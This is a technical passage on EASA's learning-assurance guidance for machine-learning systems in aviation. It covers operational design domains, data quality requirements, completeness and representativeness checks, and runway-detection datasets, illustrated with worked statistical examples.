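The team chose a uniform distribution of positions rather than rely on the radar, which would normally point the camera at the drone and place it near the centre of the image. In the initial data, 70 per cent of the objects were in a narrow central area. A network trained on these images might have missed drones at the edges, where intruders first appear. To even out the distribution, the team created new images by cropping existing ones at random positions around the drones. With this and other changes, the data set grew to more than three times its original size. Because the team defined the domain from scenarios,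 they could identify this bias, which a domain fitted to the initial data would have included in the operating conditions.

Belcaid and colleagues also dealt with some conditions by restricting where customers can use the system. A distant aeroplane can look like a drone, so they classed aeroplanes as outliers and suggested keeping them rare by not installing the system near airports. They kept another difficult case, a drone painted green to blend in with grass, inside the domain, so training and testing must cover it.

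Two of the published limits need revision. The permitted hours should depend on the season, because 10 pm in winter is dark rather than sunny or slightly cloudy. The object size limit of 100 px² is also ambiguous. Read as an area, it equals a square of 10 by 10 pixels, but the team checked that their data complied by counting objects smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, an area a hundred times larger. They probably meant the length of a side in both cases, but a supplier who read the limit as an area would collect the wrong images.

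### Ten numbers instead of an image

EASA's trajectory-prediction use case, developed with the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, has much simpler inputs. Air traffic managers in Europe predict each flight's path in space and time to find where the airspace will become overloaded. A neural network estimates how fast each aircraft will climb or descend, replacing an older calculation. It receives ten numbers representing the airline, the day of the year, the coordinates of the departure and destination airports, the aircraft's type and registration, the planned climb rate and a flight level.

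For the operational domain, EASA describes four groups of users and the events that trigger a new prediction, such as a delay or a change of route. It gives the area as that of the European Civil Aviation Conference but includes no table of operating parameters. For the constituent ODD, EASA lists the inputs but provides no parameters with ranges or distributions. This may be because the use case follows the objectives of Issue 01, which had no separate section on the two domains.

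The list of inputs is a poor substitute for an ODD. The team calculated the wind relative to each aircraft, but none of the ten final inputs describes the weather. Under Werner and colleagues' approach, weather would still belong in the ODD if it affected the climb rates in the data.

Some of the ten numbers identify things such as aircraft types and airports. If 57 stands for an airliner and 58 for a business jet, a range from 1 to 200 doesn't show which types were in the network's training data. The domain needs a list of permitted types instead. It also needs a list of permitted airports, because a new airport between Paris and Brussels would fall within the range of known coordinates even if the training data included no flights from it. EASA acknowledges that nobody had yet tested the network with an unknown airport or aircraft type.

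The project has an unusually good record of its operating conditions. The older calculation had been in service for years, so the team could use an archive of nearly every flight in the area from January 2018 to September 2020, about 370 million samples after cleaning. EASA bases its argument for complete data on this archive. But the period includes the collapse in traffic at the start of the pandemic, and the list of registrations goes out of date whenever an airline buys an aircraft.

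Using the archive also requires expert judgement. The team removed samples with climb rates above 1,000 feet per minute as physically unrealistic. Airliners routinely climb at twice that rate, and the filter removed only 0.1 per cent of the samples, so the published figure is probably a misprint. If it were correct, the filter would have excluded ordinary flights from the domain.

### Matching the method to the input

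The table of Werner and colleagues works best for a few measured quantities with known physical relations, as in collision avoidance. The developer can then calculate many of the limits from the system OD, and an engineer can check the arithmetic. Fitting a domain to data is most useful where the relations are unknown and a long record of real operation exists, as for trajectory prediction. Even then, the developer should handle categories separately, because the method of Christensen and colleagues treats the difference between two category codes as a distance. The method also places compass angles of 179 and −179 degrees far apart, although they differ by only 2 degrees.

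For images, the landing aid's developer has to start with the scenarios. It makes little sense to set limits on individual pixels or fit a domain to them, but the developer could fit a domain to the values recorded with each image, such as visibility, distance, brightness and blur. This could capture relations that have no formula, such as the one between brightness and time of day.

The domain fitted by Christensen and colleagues wrongly accepted 86 per cent of the test points outside the true domain when they used five parameters, 1,000 anchors and a fixed threshold of 0.5. The landing aid has nine parameters, so its developer should calibrate the threshold on separate flights and use the fitted region only to question the written ODD, not to replace it.

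## Data requirements derived from the domain

The landing aid's constituent ODD sets a minimum visibility of 8 km. Before collecting photographs, the developer also has to know how many should show haze, which cameras are acceptable and how precisely someone must mark the runway corners. Under objective DA-04, EASA expects the applicant to specify such details in data quality requirements (DQRs), which apply to all training, testing and verification data.

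The anticipated means of compliance starts from ED-76A, EUROCAE's standard for processing aeronautical data, such as the runway coordinates in navigation databases. For each type of data that represents an operating parameter, the applicant specifies the properties in the table. The requirements for the landing aid are invented.

| Property | Requirement for the landing aid |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The recorded distance is within 20 m of the true distance |
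| Resolution | Images have 2,000 by 1,500 pixels, and visibility is in steps of 1 km |
| Quality of annotation | Each marked corner is within 0.5 pixels of its true position |
| Integrity | A checksum shows that no image file has changed since the flight |
| Origin | The flight, camera and date are on record for every image |
| Timeliness | Images are less than five years old and show the current style of runway markings |
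| Completeness | Every bin of conditions contains enough images |
| Representativeness | The share of hazy images matches the airfields' weather records |
| Format | Images are uncompressed, and distances are in kilometres |

A checksum detects accidental changes to a file, but not a value that was wrong from the start, such as a distance in nautical miles recorded as kilometres. EASA deals with deliberate tampering separately, under information security.

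The requirements may be stricter at higher assurance levels. For data from external sources, such as landing videos from the internet, EASA lets the applicant treat a later stage as the origin if they explain how the data were managed up to that point. That can be difficult if nobody knows which camera took the video.

### From a visibility limit to a list of images

The 8 km limit traces back to the 5 km limit in the system OD, and the DQR for visibility should record this link. If an engineer later lowers the network's limit to 7 km, the team can see which images are missing.

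Airfield weather reports are a convenient source for the visibility of each image. Under international rules, they give visibility between 5 and 10 km in steps of 1 km, rounded down, and group everything from 10 km upwards together. This coarse scale suits the landing aid because visibility above 10 km does not affect the permitted distance. The developer can use two bins, 8 to 10 km and 10 km or more. The developer cannot tell from the reports whether images in the upper bin include both 12 km and 40 km visibility, and would need another instrument to check the full distribution.

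Visibility has to be combined with other parameters. With five bins for distance (0.3 to 1 km, then steps of 1 km up to 5 km) and three for brightness (40 to 100, 100 to 160 and 160 to 215), there are 30 combinations to fill. The constituent ODD limits distance to at most half the visibility. This excludes half of the area where visibility is 8 to 10 km and distance is 4 to 5 km, so images from that half don't count.

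The rule of three can suggest a minimum number of test images. If the model processes 300 independent images without a failure, its failure rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Independent images have to come from separate approaches, though one approach can supply an image for each distance bin. Each of the six combinations of visibility and brightness therefore needs 300 approaches. That makes 1,800 approaches in total, half of them in hazy weather, or 300 hours of flying at six approaches an hour. No comparable formula gives the amount of training data, so the team has to add images until the validation results stop improving.

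Choosing the bins takes the most judgement. An image taken at dusk with the runway lights on, with an average brightness of 45, falls into the same bin as one taken on an overcast afternoon, with an average brightness of 95. The network may perform much worse on one kind of image than the other, yet the bin could be full and still contain almost no dusk images. People who know the camera and the network have to decide where to divide the range, and failures during validation may show that they chose wrongly.

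#### How accurate the labels must be

In the earlier example of converting the network for the aircraft, the network's largest error on the test images was 4.2 pixels and the limit was 5. The team measures that error against the labels, so if a label can be wrong by 0.5 pixels, the true error could be 4.7 pixels, and the allowance for the conversion shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3 pixels. If a label can be wrong by 1 pixel, the network might exceed its limit even before the conversion.

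A program can label images by projecting the runway's known coordinates into each picture. With the landing aid's camera, a coordinate 3 m too far to one side moves the label by about 1 pixel at 5 km, but by 17 pixels at 0.3 km. An error of 0.1 degrees in the aeroplane's recorded attitude moves the label by 3 pixels at any distance. The developer might therefore let the program make a first estimate and have people correct it. The people correcting labels need written instructions, for example on whether a corner is where the white paint ends or where the asphalt ends. If another company does the labelling, EASA expects the applicant to set the quality that company must achieve.

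In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) found coordinate errors of this kind in an open database of the world's runways. The corners were usually a few metres off, which the researchers consider enough to make a label unusable. The same coordinates can correspond to slightly different places in different virtual globes and flight simulators, so one set of corrections was not enough. The team pointed a virtual camera straight down at each runway threshold, trained a detector to find the painted stripes there, and calculated separate corner coordinates for each image source.

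### The same preparation on the ground and in flight

Under objective DA-05, the applicant specifies how to prepare data for the model, both during development and in operation. For example, the landing aid's software might halve the width and height of each image before the network receives it, either by averaging each group of four pixels or by keeping one pixel from each group. Keeping one pixel leaves more jagged edges, so a network trained on averaged images could perform worse in flight if the onboard software kept single pixels, even with the same camera and weather. The requirement should therefore specify which method to use.

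It should also state the step in the process at which each limit applies. When an image is scaled to half its width and height, an error of 0.5 pixels becomes 0.25 pixels, and a distant runway that was 10 pixels wide becomes 5 pixels wide.

Objective DM-04 covers cleaning the collected data. EASA mentions harmonising units, correcting wrong values and filling in missing ones, and asks for a check after every change that the data still meet the DQRs. One option EASA gives for filling gaps is to use the average, but this would be a mistake for visibility. If the average were 20 km, every image without a weather report would count as clear, including any taken in haze.

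### Keeping test runways out of training

Under objective DM-01, the applicant chooses where the data will come from and gathers what the constituent ODD and the DQRs call for. Under DM-06, the applicant should split the data into training, validation and test sets that are sufficiently independent. EASA suggests that the test set could share some data with the other two sets in low-criticality applications, but should share no data points with them in safety-related applications.

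Under that wording alone, a developer could train on one frame of a video and test on the next, because they are different data points. The landing aid needs a stricter rule that assigns each airport, with all its images, either to testing or to development. Dividing the data by runway direction would not work, because runways 09 and 27 are the same strip seen from opposite ends, and parallel runways share the same surroundings. Bougacha and colleagues reserve about half of their airports for testing, which leaves much less variety in the training data.

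The rule must also cover simulated images, because training on a simulated version of a test airport exposes the network to that airport's layout before the test. An exception would be reasonable for an aid limited to a fixed list of airfields, where the developer could train on those runways and test on later flights to them. The landing aid's OD includes any hard runway of at least 1,200 m, so this exception does not apply.

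### How one team built a runway data set

Cappi and colleagues' study of LARD, a runway-detection data set, is the most complete published attempt to carry out these steps for a landing system. Their ML constituent has three stages. A network draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position. Cappi and colleagues designed LARD for the first stage.

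Their first image-level domain was the infinite set of images a camera could take during a landing, which they call unexploitable. They used geometry to make it more specific. The aircraft's position and attitude, together with the camera's focal length, determine where the runway appears in the image. One matrix converts the runway's coordinates to positions relative to the camera, and a second converts those positions to pixels. These conversions turn the ranges of the approach cone into ranges for the runway's position, shape and size in the image.

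They also sorted what an image shows into four groups of "concepts". Primary concepts, such as the runway's four-sided outline and main markings, are essential for recognising it. Secondary ones, such as a control tower or tyre marks, help but may be absent, so the network has to work without them. Tertiary ones, such as the colour of the surrounding fields, should make no difference. The last group contains signs that the object is something else, such as cars on a motorway. The grouping depends on distance, because the markings that distinguish a runway from a motorway may be invisible from several kilometres away.

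The team then set four DQRs and checked the data against them.

| Requirement | Check | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable source | The team chose Google Earth Studio for its image quality and control of the camera | A systematic comparison with real images is future work |
| Completeness | Plots of aircraft positions in the cone and of airports around the world | No bad weather or night |
| Representativeness | Comparison of the runway's position, shape and size in training and test images | Few images in which the runway appears large |
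| Accuracy | A program projects the runway corners into each simulated image | Parts of the cockpit can hide corners in real footage |

The training set in *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) has 14,433 simulated images of 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,221 simulated images of 79 runways at 40 other airports, and 103 hand-labelled frames from real landing videos. (These add up to 2,324, but the paper gives a total of 2,315.) The training set averages about 451 images per runway. Ducoffe and colleagues chose this as a compromise, because thousands of images of one runway would be too similar, while a few dozen would include few extreme positions. With only 32 runways, the training set still has less variety than a reader might expect from 14,433 images.

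Google Earth Studio makes the images by projecting satellite pictures onto a three-dimensional landscape. The tool could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so Cappi and colleagues restricted the domain to clear daylight. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary the weather and light. An applicant seeking approval for the landing aid could not exclude haze and twilight just because a tool cannot draw them, since pilots expect to use the aid in both.

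To check representativeness, Cappi and colleagues assumed that the test set reflects the domain faithfully and compared the training set with it. The same program generated nearly all of both sets, so similar distributions are to be expected and are little evidence that the data match real landings. The few real frames did differ, with the runway slightly towards the bottom right, probably because of where the cameras were mounted in the cockpits. The published checks do not cover the concepts.

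The completeness plots show that the training positions span the whole cone, but they would not readily show how many images lie outside it. The monitoring study described earlier found that about 36 per cent of the training images it used lay outside the cone, probably because the generator starts from the middle of each range and adds Gaussian noise, which has no fixed limit. This method also produces few images near the edges of the domain. Counting the images inside and outside every range would have exposed both problems.

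#### What the second version changed

Bougacha and colleagues draw values evenly from each range instead. They also raise the yaw limit from 10 degrees to 24 far from the runway and 18.5 close to it, which is enough for a small aeroplane in a 15-knot crosswind. The new version includes airports with several runways, which handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic.

The dataset has about 110,000 images from five sources, roughly a quarter fewer than planned. The team discarded images with missing markings or distorted runways, and those where the camera was inside a hillside. This cleaning is necessary, but it could leave mountain airports with fewer images than planned, so a developer should recount the images in each bin after cleaning.

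Their experiments also tested whether training data should stop at the edge of the domain. They trained one detector to report a runway only when the aircraft was inside its approach cone, and a second to report runways also when the aircraft was slightly outside the cone. The test images contained 8,178 runways in the slightly-outside group, of which the first detector found 57 per cent and the second 95 per cent. On the strict domain, however, the second detector had an average precision of 0.63, compared with 0.70 for the first. Average precision penalises missed runways, false detections and badly placed boxes, and the second detector's extra detections counted as false. In the landing aid, these detections could be a real fault if the display guided the pilot towards a neighbouring runway.

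### When simulated images can fill a gap

When the collected data are incomplete or unrepresentative, EASA allows the developer under DM-01 to alter existing images (data augmentation) or add synthetic data, for example from a simulator.

Augmentation works best when the change has a simple physical or geometric meaning. Rotating an image imitates a banked aeroplane, as long as the labels rotate too. Haze is also fairly easy to add. A runway 3 km away keeps 47 per cent of its contrast in 12 km visibility and 32 per cent in 8 km visibility, so cutting its contrast in the clearer image by about a third imitates the hazier day. But the reduction must increase with distance across the whole picture, and real haze is brighter towards the sun.

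Darkening a noon photograph to imitate dusk is much less convincing. The photograph's average brightness may drop to 50, well inside the permitted range, but the shadows are still short and the runway lights are still off. The image would count towards the bin for dark images without giving the network an example of dusk.

EASA is more cautious about test data, which should ideally be real. Synthetic data can be added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope, where collecting real data could be dangerous. The exception is a surrogate model, which imitates a slower or larger calculation. Its test data may come entirely from a high-fidelity model, since the calculation provides the right answers. The collision-avoidance networks that replace tables of advice appear to be surrogates, but the landing aid is not, because no calculation defines what a runway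 looks like through a camera.

#### Images that match every parameter

A simulated image can have the right visibility, distance, glide path, brightness and blur but differ from a photograph in its textures, reflections or worn paint edges. The constituent ODD lists none of these last three properties, so a check against its parameters would accept the image. A simulator can also introduce two sources of error that EASA lists: differences between the cameras used in design and in operation, and reliance on a single source of data.

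Bougacha and colleagues tested how much the source of artificial images matters. They gave the same list of aircraft positions, attitudes, airports and times to three virtual globes and two flight simulators, so the recorded conditions were nearly identical. A detector trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on those from the other four sources. The detector trained on all five had the best average result. The experiment used only artificial images, so it cannot show how well any of the detectors would work with a real camera.

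In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) did test on real images, 200 taken by day and 200 at night, from eight airports that were in none of the training sets. The table gives average precision, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training data | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real day images | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 simulated day images | 59.0 | Not reported |
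| Real day images and simulated day images | 65.3 | Not reported |
| 5,000 simulated day images and 5,000 simulated night images | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real day images and simulated day and night images | 66.8 | 43.4 |

By day, a network trained only on simulated images did as well as one trained on real images, but it needed ten times as many, from 199 airports instead of 19. Pretraining on ordinary photographs probably helped too. Combining real and simulated images was clearly better than using either alone, so simulation is worth using even where real data exist.

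The night results are the best evidence that simulation can help with a condition missing from the real training data. However, they do not isolate the effect of the simulated night images, because the detectors trained on those images were also trained on many more airports than the detector trained on real images. Night scores for the detectors trained only on daytime simulation would have helped to separate the two effects. The best night score, 43.8, came from a method that trains the network to represent real and simulated runways similarly, and it was still far below the daytime scores. Chigot and colleagues could measure that difference only because they had real night images for testing.

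A simulator also leaves out conditions its users did not think of. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, describe a tool under development that generates scenarios from a formal ODD, inside the domain and at its edges, and a simulator that can show rain, snow, fog and changing daylight. This fills bins efficiently, but if snow is missing from the ODD, the generated scenarios will probably omit it too. Real flights can still capture a snow-covered runway even if nobody planned to collect such images.

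For the landing aid, the developer could write a measurable DQR for the simulator's suitability. The team would recreate several hundred recorded approaches in the simulator, with the same position, light and weather, and compare the network's corner errors on each photograph and its simulated copy. Similar errors would support using the simulator in those conditions. The developer most needs the simulator for bins with too few photographs, but those bins also have too few pairs to compare, so the support there is weakest.

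## Completeness and representativeness of the data

The images collected for the landing aid have to be checked against the constituent ODD. Under objective DM-07, EASA expects the applicant to verify throughout data management that the data meet the DQRs. Completeness and representativeness are the data properties that depend most directly on the ODD, and EASA calls them a prerequisite for good performance on unseen data.

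A data set is complete if it covers the whole constituent ODD as thoroughly as the DQRs specify. It is representative if its key characteristics have much the same distribution as the inputs in the intended use. Suppose 2 per cent of the landing aid's approaches take place in haze (visibility of 8 to 10 km) and 5 per cent in twilight, and that the two are independent. The developer has two sets of 1,000 images, and the DQRs require at least 30 images for each combination.

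| Conditions | Share of approaches | Images in set A | Images in set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | 93.1% | 931 | 250 |
| Clear, twilight | 4.9% | 49 | 250 |
| Hazy, day | 1.9% | 19 | 250 |
| Hazy, twilight | 0.1% | 1 | 250 |

Set A is representative but incomplete. If the network missed the runway corners on every approach in hazy twilight, set A would show only one failure. A team that kept the same proportions would need 30,000 images to get 30 from hazy twilight.

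Set B is complete, but half of its images are hazy. At the failure rates in the earlier example, 3 per cent in haze and 0.5 per cent in clear air, the network would fail on 1.75 per cent of the images in set B but on only 0.55 per cent of the images it receives in flight.

### Counting images in cells

According to EASA, one way to check completeness is to count the data points in every combination of intervals, such as the 30 combinations of visibility, distance and brightness in the previous section. EASA calls each combination a hypercube, or cell for short.

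The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of parameters. The landing aid's constituent ODD has nine parameters, but runway surface has only one permitted value, which leaves eight to divide. Five intervals for each give 5^8, or 390,625 cells, and 30 images per cell come to about 11.7 million images. An aeroplane that flies six approaches an hour, with one usable image in each of the five distance intervals, would need 390,625 hours to collect them, or about 45 years of continuous flying. Even then, 30 images without a failure would show only that the failure rate in that cell is below about 10 per cent, by the rule of three.

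Dependent ranges can remove many cells. Suppose the developer described the aeroplane's vertical position by height instead of glide path angle. For angles of 2.5 to 4.5 degrees and distances of 0.3 to 5 km, the height runs from 13 to 394 m. If the developer divides this range into five equal intervals, 13 of the 25 combinations of height and distance lie entirely outside the permitted angles. One would put the aeroplane 350 m above the ground 500 m from the runway. Removing these combinations leaves 187,500 cells, and covering them would still take 5.6 million images.

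The rule that distance may be at most half the visibility saves much less, because with the bins from the previous section it halves some cells but removes none.

A smaller check covers every pair of parameters instead of every combination of all eight. The 28 pairs have 25 cells each, or 700 in total, and each image counts towards 28 of those cells. However, this check can miss a gap in a combination of three parameters. For data with few parameters, EASA also mentions a graph-based analysis, in which a program searches a tree of combinations for those with too few examples. It can report the broadest gaps first. "Haze in twilight" is more useful to a team planning flights than a list of the 15,625 cells inside that combination.

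The count also depends on what the team accepts as a separate data point. Thirty frames from a single approach could fill a cell, as could thirty altered copies of one photograph. EASA wants the data sets to be unambiguously traceable to the source data and every operation to be reproducible. A reviewer can use the traceability record to count the flights that supplied a cell's data instead of the files in it.

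When the data are images, a cell filled from thirty different flights can still be unrepresentative. All thirty photographs might show runways among green fields, with none beside a harbour or a motorway. EASA accepts that nobody can codify every possible background. Dividing each pixel's brightness into intervals is impractical, because even with only two intervals, dark and bright, for each of the camera's 3 million pixels, the number of cells would have about 900,000 digits. Counting cells therefore checks the conditions in which the images were taken, but little of their content.

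### Covering a collision-avoidance domain

EASA doesn't specify how many intervals to use or how many empty cells are acceptable. Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose allowing no empty cells. They base this on a neighbouring objective, DM-08, whose anticipated means of compliance calls for test data that cover the whole ODD.

The procedure reduces the domain before checking whether the data cover it. Engineers first merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and check that merging them hides no difference that matters to safety. They then analyse how the remaining parameters depend on one another and remove combinations that cannot occur or are not critical. Where a dependency is only statistical, they may remove unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees. Next, they divide the parameters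 into intervals, using finer intervals where a parameter has more influence on safety. A program checks for at least one data point in each remaining combination of intervals and lists the empty ones so that the engineers can create new scenarios for them.

The test case is VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft (the "intruder"). It has only five variables, so merging was unnecessary.

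| Stage | Calculation | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 100 altitude differences × 32 own vertical speeds × 32 intruder vertical speeds × 60 times × 9 previous advisories | 55,296,000 |
| One value each for the intruder's vertical speed and the previous advisory | 100 × 32 × 60 | 192,000 |
| Without encounters classed as non-critical | Two rules, explained below | 76,416 |

The first rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to come into conflict in the time left. A vertical separation of less than 100 feet counts as a conflict. The aeroplane can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and the intruder flies level. With t seconds left, a conflict is therefore possible only if the altitude difference is less than 100 + 53.3t feet. This limit is 633 feet at 10 seconds and reaches the edge of the domain, 1,500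 feet, at about 26 seconds. The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which is about half of all combinations.

The data came from simulations for earlier studies and contained 1.97 million recorded states. These states occupied only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.4 per cent. After the two rules were applied, coverage fell to 2,001 of 76,416, or 2.6 per cent, because the rules removed more than two thirds of the occupied combinations. Stefani and colleagues attribute the low coverage to the original simulations, which were not designed for it. The size of a data set alone is also a poor measure of its coverage, since this one averaged roughly 300 states per occupied combination but left 74,415 of the relevant combinations empty.

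If the team filled those cells, it would show that at least one scenario had taken place in each. Stefani and colleagues say this does not show correct behaviour there, and they call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. They also point out that a network may process two similar inputs very differently internally, so covering the parameters evenly doesn't guarantee even coverage of what the network has learned. Purely categorical parameters need separate treatment.

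Their claim that the reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination is harder to accept. An encounter in which the aircraft are moving apart is harmless only while the pilot keeps going the same way. If the network wrongly advised a descending pilot to climb back towards the intruder, it would create a conflict, and tests that skipped these encounters would never find the error. The larger reduction, from 55 million to 192,000, depends on the intruder never climbing or descending. If the intruder could also change altitude at 3,200 feet per minute, the limit at 10 seconds would rise from 633 to 1,167 feet by the researchers' own formula. Treating the previous advisory as a single value could also hide a fault that appears only after one particular advisory.

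The landing aid's developer could use the same procedure, but filling the empty cells would take far more work. A simulator can produce a missing encounter between two aircraft as a few numbers, whereas a missing combination of haze, twilight and crosswind requires either a flight on an evening with those conditions or a simulated image and evidence that it resembles a real one.

### Testing whether distributions match

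If every cell contains data, the dataset is complete, but the data may not occur in the right proportions. EASA suggests standard statistical tests for operating parameters such as altitude and for simple image properties such as brightness, and it names three such tests.

The chi-square test compares the actual count in each category with the expected count. If weather records show haze on 2 per cent of approaches, 1,000 images should include about 20 hazy ones. Suppose the data set has 40. For each category, the developer squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The sum for hazy and haze-free images is 20²/20 + 20²/980 = 20.4. With two categories, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. Because 20.4 is above this threshold, the developer concludes that the proportions do not match.

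The Z-test compares averages. Suppose flight recordings show an average brightness of 130 with a standard deviation of 30, and 900 images in the data set average 133. The standard error is 30/√900 = 1, so the difference of 3 gives a Z value of 3. This exceeds the usual limit of 1.96, so the test flags the small difference. The test can also miss a large mismatch. If half of the images had a brightness of 100 and the other half 160, the average would be 130 and the Z value would be 0.

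The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would detect that, because it compares whole distributions. For every possible value, the developer compares the share of the data set at or below it with the share expected in operation, then takes the largest gap. Suppose 30 per cent of the images have a glide path below 3.0 degrees, against 22 per cent in service. The largest gap is then at least 0.08. The limit for 1,000 images is about 1.36/√1,000, or 0.043, so this data set fails.

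All three tests become stricter as the data set grows. With 100,000 images, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov limit is 0.0043, and a team could fail over a difference of half a percentage point that has no effect on the network. With 50 images, the limit is about 0.19, and a gap of 15 percentage points would pass. A pass on a small data set is therefore weak evidence of a match. The applicant should state in advance how large a difference is tolerable, then show that the real difference is smaller. Similarly, EASA warns against justifying a technique after the fact and wants applicants to set requirements for choosing and verifying it first.

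Testing parameters one at a time also misses combinations. A data set with the right shares of haze and twilight could contain no images of haze in twilight. Each test also needs something to compare the data with. Airfields have years of visibility records, but nobody knows the distribution of image brightness until the camera has flown on the aeroplane for some time.

### Tests on the images themselves

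EASA says simple parameters may be "too shallow" for images and describes several methods that use more of each image. Most of these methods first reduce the image to a much smaller set of numbers.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most. An analyst plots the data along the first two or three and looks for clusters and empty areas, which may indicate gaps. The plot can also hide gaps, because points spread over the surface of a hollow ball look like a filled disc when projected onto two dimensions. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly and suggests thinning out dense clusters or adding data elsewhere. This may improve completeness, but a representative data set should have dense clusters where operations are concentrated.

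Entropy, roughly the amount of variation within an image, can point to complex scenes that may need more examples. Sample-wise similarity compares two data sets, such as training and test images. Similarity is weak evidence when the same program generated both sets, as with the LARD runway images.

EASA's earlier work with Daedalean describes a more general scheme, in which the check is a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that the data come from the intended distribution. The function evaluates a whole data set, unlike the detectors that check single images in flight. The applicant verifies it by confirming that it returns a high probability for data known to be in distribution and a low one for data known to be outside it. The test data are easy to prepare because they don't need runway-corner labels. The weak point is the choice of outside examples. Photographs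 taken at night are easy to reject, and a function that rejects them may still accept a data set with too little haze.

### What the MLEAP project found

When EASA released Issue 02, it was waiting for better answers from the MLEAP research project. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the two-year project with European Union funding. According to EASA, the project aimed to identify concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. The MLEAP Consortium published the results in *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024).

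The main result on completeness and representativeness is that no single method is good enough. Most existing tools measure data quality in general, and their results need expert interpretation. The MLEAP Consortium found it fairly easy to compare two data sets, but calls judging a single data set against the real world an open challenge. Because the true distribution is seldom known, it recommends using the ODD as the reference. Methods should be combined, some before training and some after, when the model's errors can reveal gaps in the data that nobody anticipated.

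In the experiments, whether data counted as representative depended heavily on the reference population. One data set consisted of recorded radio speech between pilots and air traffic controllers, with women speaking in 25 per cent of the samples. The consortium judged it unrepresentative because women make up 4.9 per cent of pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians worldwide, though maintenance technicians are unlikely to be the intended users of such a system. When the consortium looked at each role separately, women made up 5.6 per cent of the pilot samples, close to the reference of about 5 per cent, and half of the controller samples, against a reference of 20 per cent. A developer might want an even split for training, so that the model learns men's and women's voices equally well, but need different proportions to estimate the model's error rate in service.

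A second experiment used about 94 million entries from the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The consortium sorted them into four risk classes by the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. The classes for 0 to 10 seconds and for more than 40 seconds each held 40 per cent of the entries. The two classes in between held 10 per cent each, which the consortium judged inadequate. These percentages are weak evidence about real encounters because they reflect how closely the tables' chosen time values, such as 0, 1, 5 and 10 seconds, are spaced.

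For distance between the aircraft, 95 per cent of the entries fell into the class above 2,000 feet, and none fell between 1,001 and 2,000 feet. The consortium attributed this to its arbitrary class boundaries and concluded that experts should define the classes before anyone looks at the data. This is sensible, but changing the boundaries would not add entries between 1,001 and 2,000 feet. A reviewer should find out whether the designers of the tables left that range empty on purpose.

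The third case, the inspection of aircraft for damage, had too few images of lightning strikes, which is a more basic problem. There were 28 for training, 6 for validation and 3 for testing, and three test images are too few for any method to measure representativeness well. An off-the-shelf tool also found that two of the 28 training images were near-duplicates.

EASA had expected the project to supply further means of compliance, with criteria for when to use them, but the consortium describes its catalogue of methods as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive and sets no general thresholds. It suggests, as a reasonable first step, that applicants document whether they have ensured completeness and representativeness, which methods they used, and why. Experts would then assess the argument. An applicant today would still have to propose and defend thresholds.

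### Even sampling and operational sampling

EASA describes representative data as sampled independently and "uniformly (according to the right distribution)" from the input space. Read literally, the phrase contradicts itself unless the right distribution is uniform. Uniform sampling gives every part of the domain equal weight, roughly as in set B, while sampling flights as they occur produces something like set A. EASA probably means that the selection should not over-represent any inputs relative to the intended distribution, but an applicant still has to decide which distribution that is.

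The right proportions depend on what the data are for. Roughly even coverage is more useful for training and for finding weaknesses, because the network needs enough rare examples to learn from and testers need enough to see failures. Data used to predict how often the aid will fail in service have to match the proportions found in operations. *MLEAP Final Report*, the project's executive summary by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, describes a necessary trade-off, since developers must amplify rare cases for a model to learn them correctly.

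For test data, the landing aid's developer can avoid much of this trade-off by weighting the results. Suppose the test set has 5,000 hazy and 5,000 clear images, and the network fails on 3 per cent of the first group and 0.5 per cent of the second. If w is the share of approaches in haze, the failure rate in service is

3% × w + 0.5% × (1 − w)

This gives the earlier rates of 0.55 per cent when w is 2 per cent, and 2 per cent at the hazy airfield, where w is 60 per cent. Both estimates use the same images, so if the weather records turn out to be wrong, the developer can correct the weights without another flight.

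An evenly covered test set also lets the developer claim that, apart from sampling error, the failure rate cannot exceed 3 per cent, the rate in the worse group, whatever the mix of haze and clear air. This figure is cautious, but it suits an aid that operators may use at airfields the developer has never studied.

Weighting corrects only the proportions between groups, so the images within each group still have to represent that group. If all 5,000 hazy images came from one coastal airfield, the 3 per cent would apply to haze at that airfield, and weighting could not turn it into an estimate for haze over a city.

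### From a test result to a performance claim

A failure rate is an average over some distribution of inputs, so it has no definite meaning until the applicant specifies that distribution. The mathematics of testing makes this dependence explicit. Let p be the network's true failure rate, and let p̂ be the rate observed on n independent test images drawn from the same distribution as the inputs in service. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two differ by ε or more:

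P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For 95 per cent confidence, the developer sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for ε, which gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 images, ε is about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of operating parameters.

Suppose the landing aid's network is tested on 10,000 images, 2 per cent of them hazy, and fails on 55. The developer can state with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below 1.91 per cent, which is the observed rate of 0.55 per cent plus a margin of 1.36. At the hazy airfield, the true rate is 2 per cent. The limit is wrong there because the test images came from a different distribution. Testing more images of the same mix would make the limit less accurate for the hazy airfield, since it would move closer to 0.55 per cent while the true rate there stayed at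 2 per cent.

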